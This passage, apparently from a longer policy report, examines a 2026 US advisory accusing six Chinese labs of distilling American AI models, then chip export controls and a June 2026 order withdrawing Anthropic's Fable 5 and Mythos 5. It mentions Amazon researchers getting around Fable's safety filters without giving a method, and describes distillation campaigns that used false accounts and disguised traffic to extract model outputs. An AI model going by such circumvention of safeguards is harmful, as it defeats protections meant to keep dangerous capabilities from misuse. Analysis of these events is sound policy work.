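The three agencies expressed no doubt about this judgement, although they used the word "likely" elsewhere in the same summary. They also applied it equally to all six companies, despite describing DeepSeek's and Moonshot's campaigns in detail and giving Alibaba's only a few lines. They mentioned no specialists who disagree, such as Lambert or Toner, and no finding that would change their minds. An analyst writing under Directive 203 would have to explain the uncertainty and consider other explanations.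 The directive may not apply, because CISA is not an intelligence agency and an advisory is a different kind of document, but the agencies still put their authority behind the judgement.

The agencies also claimed, more modestly, that distillers develop models significantly faster and at lower cost. They gave no figures for this either, but it is much easier to believe, and even without the stronger claim it would justify nearly all the defences they recommended.

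On the day the agencies' advisory warned that distillation was "threatening U.S. technological leadership", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to the Associated Press (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile if "leadership" means having the best models. They are compatible if it means market share, because a company that only copies could still take customers from American developers by charging less.

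### The word "likely"

The agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". On Directive 203's scale, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and offered awareness as an inference. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also noted that the agencies had alleged awareness, not direction, and advised readers against "rounding up".

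The judgement is also vague about timing. By September 2026 the Chinese government certainly knew of the accusations, since Commerce officials had raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. If the agencies meant that Beijing knew about the campaigns in late 2024, they were making a much stronger claim and should have said what supported it. In a second passage they extended the judgement from six companies to "the China-based AI sector", again without giving a reason.

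Some of the exaggeration of Beijing's role came from news reports. CyberScoop wrote that political leaders in Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) attributed the attempted theft to China itself in its headline. Whether a government tolerated the campaigns or ordered them affects what diplomacy can achieve. A government that knows about them and does nothing is declining to enforce foreign companies' terms of service, as many governments would, and diplomats might persuade it to act. If it ordered the campaigns, they would have to persuade it to abandon its own policy.

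### DeepSeek's dates

Readers can check part of the advisory against public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several named American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first version of V3 on 26 December 2024 and the first version of R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Before the first R1? | By mid-2025? |
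|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No |

The charitable explanation is that DeepSeek reused both names for later versions. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 at the end of May, according to the blog post *DeepSeek V3.1 Release*. DeepSeek's change log dates V3.1 to 21 August and V3.2-Exp, an experimental version, to 29 September. Its *Transparency* page dates the full V3.2 to 1 December. If the agencies used "V3" to mean the whole family, the December model could have learned from everything on the list.

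This helps with V3 but leaves two problems. The agencies described R1 as the model "released in early 2025", and even its May update came before four of the listed models existed. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* page dates that model's release to 29 September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it by mid-2025, whatever it called its own models. The agencies may have meant late 2025, or they may have combined many months of DeepSeek's traffic in one list and attached it to the two best-known products.

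The error also affects their claim that DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the first V3, and most of the listed models did not exist when DeepSeek trained it. Journalists and investors were wrong to treat the figure as the full cost of the model, but DeepSeek had disclosed in the report that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

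None of this suggests that the agencies invented the campaign. DeepSeek may well have queried GPT-5 in August and used the answers in a later version of V3. But the impossible dates suggest that the agencies observed the queries and inferred which model those queries had helped to train, and the advisory does not distinguish the observation from the inference.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". The timing is possible but very tight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in early June 2026 and was correcting the announcement on 9 June. It suspended the model for all users on 12 June because of a US government order and restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been generally available for less than three weeks in total.

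Moonshot could have collected a great many of Fable's answers in that time. Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page places K3 in the "3T class", meaning around three trillion parameters, and a model of that size takes months to train, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stage of the work. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3, though it could help later models.

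Lambert's view and the agencies' can both be partly right. Moonshot may have gathered Fable data for K3 but been able to use only a little of it, or it may have kept training K3 until it published the weights, which it had scheduled for 27 July. Some of the data may instead have come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in Fable's place when Anthropic's filters flagged a request as distillation.

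Kratsios had made the same accusation in July, writing on X that the government had "information" to support it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* noted that he published no evidence. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His caution is more credible because OpenAI would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

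Anthropic is well placed to settle much of this. It introduced a rule to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so in July it held records of when Moonshot's accounts had used the model and how much they had received. If it preserved those records, an independent examiner could compare them with Moonshot's release dates. The agencies labelled their advisory "Version 1.0" and could correct both sets of dates in a second version.

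### Firmer words and earlier commitments

The claims about distillation became firmer or broader as they passed from one speaker to another.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Kratsios, in NSTM-4 | "Information indicating" campaigns by entities mainly in China |
| April | Kratsios, in public | The United States "has evidence" |
| 22 July | Kratsios, on X | "Information" that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 |
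| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3 |
| November | House chairmen | Beijing is using "stolen intelligence to close the gap" |

New evidence may explain part of this. Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in September than in February, and the agencies had five months after NSTM-4 to investigate. But the same official used "information indicating" and "evidence" at about the same time, so in that case only the wording changed.

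By September the administration had also committed itself to a policy. In June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered frontier models protected from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July Bessent said that sanctions and trade blacklisting "will be on the table". The agencies' advisory refers to both NSPM-11 and NSTM-4, according to SecureWorld.

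This order of events resembles the pattern Rovner found in earlier cases, in which leaders try to convince the public of a threat and then need the intelligence agencies to agree. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that the agencies briefed Kratsios early and published the details once they could. No public evidence shows that anyone pressured the analysts. But an analyst who doubted the Fable claim in August would have had to contradict a senior White House official, little more than a year after Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council over Venezuela.

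### Whether the laboratories act for the state

The House chairmen went further than the agencies and wrote that developers of AI models increasingly "answer to Beijing". This could mean that Chinese law obliges the laboratories to cooperate, that the state funds them, that the army is a customer, or that officials direct their work, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law's exact wording probably matters little, because a company that refused a serious request could not expect an independent court to protect it. If Chinese intelligence wanted the answers that DeepSeek had collected from Claude, it could probably get them. But the power to demand help doesn't show that the government asked a laboratory to distil anything. American law also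 lets intelligence agencies compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' messages, though with more judicial oversight. That does not make every product of those companies a government project.

State support is also plausible for many of the laboratories. The chairmen reported that leading developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. They added that China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That policy rewards laboratories for releasing strong, cheap models, and distillation is one way to build them. This gives laboratories an incentive to distill but does not instruct them to, and they have ordinary commercial incentives as well. In July Moonshot was trying to close a funding round at up to $50 billion and considering a listing in Hong Kong, so it had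 a strong commercial reason to impress investors with K3, whatever Beijing wanted.

The evidence of military ties is more worrying, but it varies by company. The chairmen devoted an annex of their report to Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber operations branch. Zhipu had protested in January 2025 that the Commerce Department had no factual basis for blacklisting it. In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and related organizations. Reuters could not verify this, and DeepSeek did not comment. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memorandum alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military.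 Alibaba called this completely false.

Procurement records are hard to interpret when a model's weights are public. An army unit can buy a server with DeepSeek's model installed from an unrelated supplier, and DeepSeek may never learn of the sale. A contract for DeepSeek's engineers to adapt the model would be much stronger evidence of cooperation. But selling to the military does not make a company an agent of the state. NSPM-11 ordered the American military to adopt frontier AI faster, and the companies that supply it remain private. Military use is still a legitimate concern, because capabilities that a lab copied for commercial reasons can end up in a weapon or a cyberattack.

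To show that Beijing directed the distillation, the US government would need evidence such as an order to distil, a state grant for doing so or officials who took part in a campaign. Neither Kratsios's memorandum nor the agencies' judgement of awareness provides this. SecureWorld's account of transfer stations even suggests the opposite. It reports that they are designed to get around Chinese access controls as well as American ones, so the laboratories were apparently using a market that broke their own government's rules. Beijing may tolerate that market because it is useful, but this would not mean that it runs the market.

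Scholarship on Chinese companies gives reason to doubt both that they are independent of the state and that they simply carry out its orders. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that the Chinese state has more control over private companies, and less over state-owned ones, than its shareholdings suggest, and that Chinese state capitalism owed more to companies capturing the state than to the state owning companies. On this view, a laboratory with good connections in Beijing may be using them to get money and protection for its own plans. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argued in 2022 that the Communist Party had since tightened its hold on business, and that foreign governments had responded by treating Chinese companies in general as security risks. Beijing thus bears some responsibility for the suspicion. Outsiders can't easily tell an independent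 company from one under instructions, which is a reason to guard against what a company might do but not proof that it has done it.

### Altering answers in secret

The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" for accounts they suspect of distillation. According to SecureWorld's summary, companies could give shallower reasoning, use a different but correct line of reasoning, or change the style. They would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. The agencies wanted companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes.

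The Next Web objected that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. If 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 95% of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would then belong to honest customers. A real detector might be much better, but outsiders would struggle to find out, because customers who do not know their answers have been degraded cannot complain.

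Anthropic had chosen a more open method for Fable 5. It told users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place, including when it suspected distillation, and so accepted that some distillers would notice. The agencies' milder options are also easier to defend than shallower reasoning. A correct answer in an unusual style does a customer little harm. If the same style later appeared in a Chinese model, it would help show that the developer had trained on those answers, which is the kind of evidence the advisory lacks.

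### China's reply

The Chinese government has denied the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the United States had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Georgetown University translation). The ministry also pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the releases of American and Chinese models. This is a good argument for Fable 5 and K3, and close to Lambert's, but it does not explain campaigns that lasted many months.

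The translators observed that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Its response to the September advisory was similar. According to the Associated Press, the ministry called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice", and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the claims about false accounts and disguised traffic. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

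Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the April memorandum as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease over Chinese progress and especially over open models. They may be right about the motive, but the accusation could still be true. It would also be wrong to treat a denial as evidence of guilt, as American analysts did when they dismissed Iraq's explanations as cover stories. The companies could strengthen their case by publishing where the training data for R1 and K3 came from, and the agencies could strengthen theirs by correcting the dates.

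## Chip export controls and the case for slowing diffusion

A laboratory that has collected millions of answers from an American model still needs chips to train its own model on them. The United States has restricted China's supply of those chips since 2022, and these restrictions remain its main attempt to slow diffusion. Supporters claim only that the controls slow Chinese progress, not stop it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier models. It says the United States can use the time gained to tighten enforcement, build up allied supply and put its own AI to use first.

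The case for using chip export controls to slow the spread of AI depends on four premises. Access to advanced chips must limit what a laboratory can build, and the capability it loses without them must matter militarily. The controls must also reduce access despite smuggling, stockpiles and Chinese production, and the benefits of the delay must outweigh its drawbacks.

### The rules and their reversals

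The October 2022 rule stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined those chips partly by how fast they exchange data, because training a large model means linking thousands of them. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China nearly the same processor under the name H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying on link speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

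The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule's main measure became total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the limit.

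| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Not allowed |

The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS released a week before President Biden left office, extended the controls to most of the world. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the framework covered both AI models and large clusters of chips. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Until 2027, each remaining country had a default cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s, though approved data-centre operators could exceed it. The framework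 also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, complaining that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. But the administration left the text in place for another 18 months, which caused confusion. The framework had moved an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether that requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June.

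Policy on individual chips changed faster. The administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that America gains if China depends on its chips. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In a December post quoted by ArcaMax, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% "paid to the United States of America". BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026. A House committee responded within a week by voting 42–2 for a bill to require licences for such chips, according to Roll Call (2026).

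By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). On 16 November BIS issued a rule against remote access. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must identify their users, and exporters need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A day later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

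### How far chips limit a laboratory

Chinese developers themselves support the first premise. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. FDD adds that Huawei's alternatives have less memory bandwidth, weaker links and immature software, so a laboratory using them needs more chips and electricity for the same result.

How long a shortage delays a laboratory depends on how fast the whole field learns to do more with less. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months up to 2023, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. If that rate still holds, a laboratory with $1/k$ of a rival's computing power, and no prospect of getting more, will reach the rival's present level after

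$$d = 8\log_2 k$$

months. With a quarter of the computing power it is 16 months behind, and with a tenth about 27. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months, which would correspond to a disadvantage of less than two to one. Yet it also found that Anthropic alone had outspent MiniMax and Z.ai together by more than ten to one. Part of the difference is misleading, because American companies use much of their computing to serve customers. The rest suggests that Chinese laboratories make up for missing chips with rented servers, published methods and distillation. Chips do limit them, but less than the spending figures imply.

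DeepSeek is the usual counter-example, since its R1 model came close to the American frontier in January 2025. FDD replies that DeepSeek relied on chips from before the controls or chips rented abroad. But according to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally under the 2022 rule. Because the rule failed to cover those chips, R1's performance is poor evidence that chips don't matter.

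### Military importance

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has made the strongest claims for the second premise. He said such chips are behind "everything taking place on the battlefields" in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and also shape decisions about nuclear weapons. He called them "the cutting edge of warfare" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

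Some military uses of AI need few advanced chips. A small onboard computer can steer a drone to its target, and an army that wants data-centre chips to plan operations may need only a few thousand, which smugglers can supply even under strict controls. Restricting hundreds of thousands of chips therefore slows commercial laboratories more than it limits the army, unless the army depends on the models those laboratories train. Armies sometimes do, and a frontier model could directly help them with cyberattacks or intelligence analysis.

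An Nvidia spokesman answered that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology", according to Times of AI's *U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms With Empty Offices* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Chinese military papers that Reuters found suggest that the military's researchers will use American AI when they can get it. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as having ties to the Chinese military, but that can mean many things. The case for slowing diffusion depends on how much military capability China loses for each month of delay, and the public debate offers no good estimate of this.

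### What reaches China anyway

The evidence on the third premise is better, though every figure has a weakness. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved more than four times as many American chips.

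However, not all approved chips have been delivered, and the Chinese government has itself held back imports. In July 2026 Kessler reported "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China then let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Times of AI cites a Reuters report of some 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, far more than that quarter's sales could account for, so many of them are probably unsold stock.

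Renting access to chips may matter more than smuggling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access to powerful computing "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, US and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) asserts that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, but doesn't describe them.

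FDD treats the black market as proof that the controls work. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches at high prices, which is a poor way to supply a training run that needs thousands of identical chips for weeks. This argument is fair as long as some evidence could count against it, and price would be a good test. If smuggled chips sold in Shenzhen for little more than the same chips cost in California, the controls would no longer be restricting supply.

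### Self-reliance and the price of delay

The most common objection to the fourth premise is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Phenomenal World considers them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. FDD replies that Beijing was pursuing this policy before American chip controls began to take shape after 2019, having set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015.

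FDD is right about the origin of the policy, but that doesn't settle how fast the policy has worked. Before 2022, Chinese laboratories preferred Nvidia's chips despite the five-year plans. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had no alternative, and whose money and complaints help improve the chips. A fair test would compare the growth of China's chip industry since 2022 with its growth without the controls, which nobody can observe.

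Huang's alternative, keeping China dependent by selling to it, has not gone well. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and Beijing promptly told them not to buy H20s. China's limits on H200 imports show the same reluctance to depend on American chips. This evidence favours FDD's prediction that Beijing would never let Washington turn sales into leverage. But it also gives the critics some support, because a government that can turn away H200s must think its own industry can fill part of the gap.

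The controls have other drawbacks that are hard to measure. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, although Kress expected other customers to buy the chips. China can also retaliate, as it did in October 2025 with sweeping controls on rare earths. In return, the United States gains a delay of perhaps some months, which has little value in itself. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the 2023 controls as a wager by the United States "that time and innovation are on its side". The delay is most valuable if the United States uses the months to build something that lasts, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

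### One model, opposite conclusions

After DeepSeek released R1, both supporters and opponents of export controls took it as proof that they had been right. Phenomenal World presents the controls as caught in a "catch-22": either the ban kept American chips from DeepSeek, which means China does not need them, or DeepSeek got them anyway, which means the ban doesn't work. The article adds that it matters little which is true. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, instead argued for keeping the H20 chip out of China, saying it had "played a significant role" in DeepSeek's rise, according to Wccftech.

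The article's catch-22 depends on judging the controls by whether China can build a good model at all. Supporters promise only delay, and one strong model doesn't show how much sooner it would have arrived without the controls. The article also overlooks the H800s, which were American chips that DeepSeek could use without smuggling. But supporters can use the promise of delay to dismiss any contrary evidence, by saying that weak Chinese models show the controls are working and strong ones show the controls need tightening.

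Each reading can be tested if its holders agree in advance on what would count against it.

| Reading of a strong Chinese model | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| China does not need American chips | Purchase or training records show that the laboratory used many of them, or its progress slows when it loses them |
| The chips get through anyway | Smuggled chips stay scarce and expensive, and laboratories without rented computing fall behind |
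| The controls work but need tightening | The gap fails to widen after a real cut in access, or a laboratory matches the frontier on Chinese chips alone |

Past trends don't show which side is right, because each side can cite a period that supports it. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank in 2023 and 2024, while Washington was tightening the rules. It grew in 2025, when Washington first banned exports of the H20 chip to China and then allowed them again.

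The November 2026 rule offers a better test, because it should cut off much of the computing that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If Moonshot keeps its old pace through 2027 without finding new overseas suppliers, despite the slowdown that Reuters' sources forecast, supporters of the controls should admit that access mattered less than they thought. If it slows while laboratories with their own data centres in China do not, critics should concede that access mattered. The test is imperfect, because American companies are also improving their defences against distillation.

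### Anthropic's argument

In its February post, Anthropic argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, and that observers are therefore wrong to take that progress as evidence that export controls fail. Because distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, Anthropic concluded that the practice strengthens the case for controls, which limit both ordinary training and copying.

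If a laboratory trained its model partly on Claude's outputs, the model is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with few chips. But if this copying, known as distillation, lets a laboratory come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, as Epoch AI's rough estimate suggests, then chip controls limit Chinese AI less than their supporters hoped. The obvious remedy would then be to stop the copying with better account checks.

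The second step is weaker, because distillation needs few chips. Anthropic's servers produce the answers, so the distiller needs its own chips only for training. On Lambert's assumptions, the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax contained at most 400 billion tokens. The computation needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and a single pass over all of these would add about 3% to the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Limiting chips would therefore do little to prevent campaigns of this size. Alibaba's campaign was much larger, and the higher estimate for it, 3.8 trillion tokens, would add about a quarter.

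Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process. A laboratory needs many chips to train the base model, and many more for the reinforcement learning that turns copied answers into a strong product. Restricting either chips or copied answers may therefore make the other less useful. But a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive as a substitute, so the controls may have encouraged the campaigns that Anthropic describes. Training the same model with and without copied answers, at several levels of computing power, would show which effect is larger.

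As it stands, the argument makes the case for the controls even harder to refute, because supporters can explain away any Chinese success as the result of distillation. Anthropic, which gains from both policies, did not say what evidence would lead it to stop supporting the controls.

### Can a government trade away an existential threat?

The reversals offer another test of the security claim. According to the Copenhagen School, an actor who invokes survival denies that anyone may weigh it against other goals. The Trump administration weighed security against revenue when it asked for a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales, because a payment to the Treasury does nothing to reduce what a Chinese laboratory can do with the chips.

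Trump and Lutnick also spoke as if they were balancing interests. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion three times in 2026, but Lutnick delayed it, warning that it "will start a trade war with China". The report's sources were anonymous, and the Commerce Department denied part of the account. But according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump himself suggested that Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said, "I understand both sides of it." This evidence suggests that they saw the threat as serious enough to regulate but not existential.

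Officials may have revised their estimate. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and if the danger lies in losing the American lead, the threshold should rise as the best chips improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions that fit this reasoning. It covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limits shipments to China to half the number sold in the United States. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Bessent's position in November, that Blackwell needed new restrictions and older chips did not, also fits this reasoning.

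Bargaining also does not prove that a threat is unreal. Washington and Moscow negotiated for decades over missiles that could have destroyed both countries, but in those treaties each side gave up weapons to reduce the threat from the other's. The closest parallel in chip policy involves a September 2025 rule that extended trade restrictions to companies mostly owned by blacklisted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year that November, as part of a truce in which China suspended its new rare-earth controls. Rare earths go into American weapons, so the government was exchanging one security interest for another, which was not the purpose of the 25% payment.

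A real revision should also show in the reasoning. In the January rule, BIS justified easier sales by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", the same goal that had justified refusing them. It gave no new estimate of what the H200 could do for China's military, and it did not mention the payment. One of the rule's security conditions, independent testing in the United States, also helps the government collect that payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff on a chip made in Taiwan when it arrives in the United States for testing.

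BIS's handling of licences adds to the doubt. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. According to Times of AI, *The New York Times* visited two approved Chinese companies and found empty offices. BIS replied that it reviews every application for security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Still, strict conditions are the best evidence that officials had reconsidered the danger carefully, and the empty offices suggest that officials did not apply those conditions strictly.

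The timing supports the same conclusion. Nothing about the H20 changed between April and July 2025 except the lobbying and the state of trade talks. The November rule came days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s view that the affair was influencing policy. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) paraphrases a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security". The reversals make that charge easier to believe, even for people who think China should not have the chips.

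Officials may also have disagreed about the danger all along. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter controls, Lutnick resisted, and policy followed whoever had last persuaded the president. This inconsistency is weak evidence about how dangerous the chips are, because the officials who lost an argument may have been right. But it does show that Trump, who made the final decisions, did not treat China's access to the H200 as a matter of national survival.

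## The June 2026 order restricting access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The Trump administration, which changed its mind about chips several times in little more than a year, took about a day to force the models off the market. The order is the clearest case so far of an exceptional measure against the spread of AI capabilities. The government ended it after 18 days without having published its evidence.

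Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same system with different safeguards. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and chain them into complete attacks. In April Anthropic gave selected companies an early version through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with filters meant to block the finding and exploiting of flaws, and Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

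### From a phone call to a shutdown

The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) adds that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

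The next day officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw Fable. He replied that the bypass was narrow. The government set a 90-minute deadline. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm. Officials described a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade the company, while a source familiar with Anthropic said the warning was unexpected. Officials spent much of that time talking to one another, so both accounts could be true.

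Anthropic shut out its American customers too because it could not check nationality. Lutnick seems to have expected this. Amodei told him that the ban on foreign use "means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point," according to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's post reproduced by Backlist.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 at more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exception included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Lutnick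 kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a specific export. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and a public rule often follows. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

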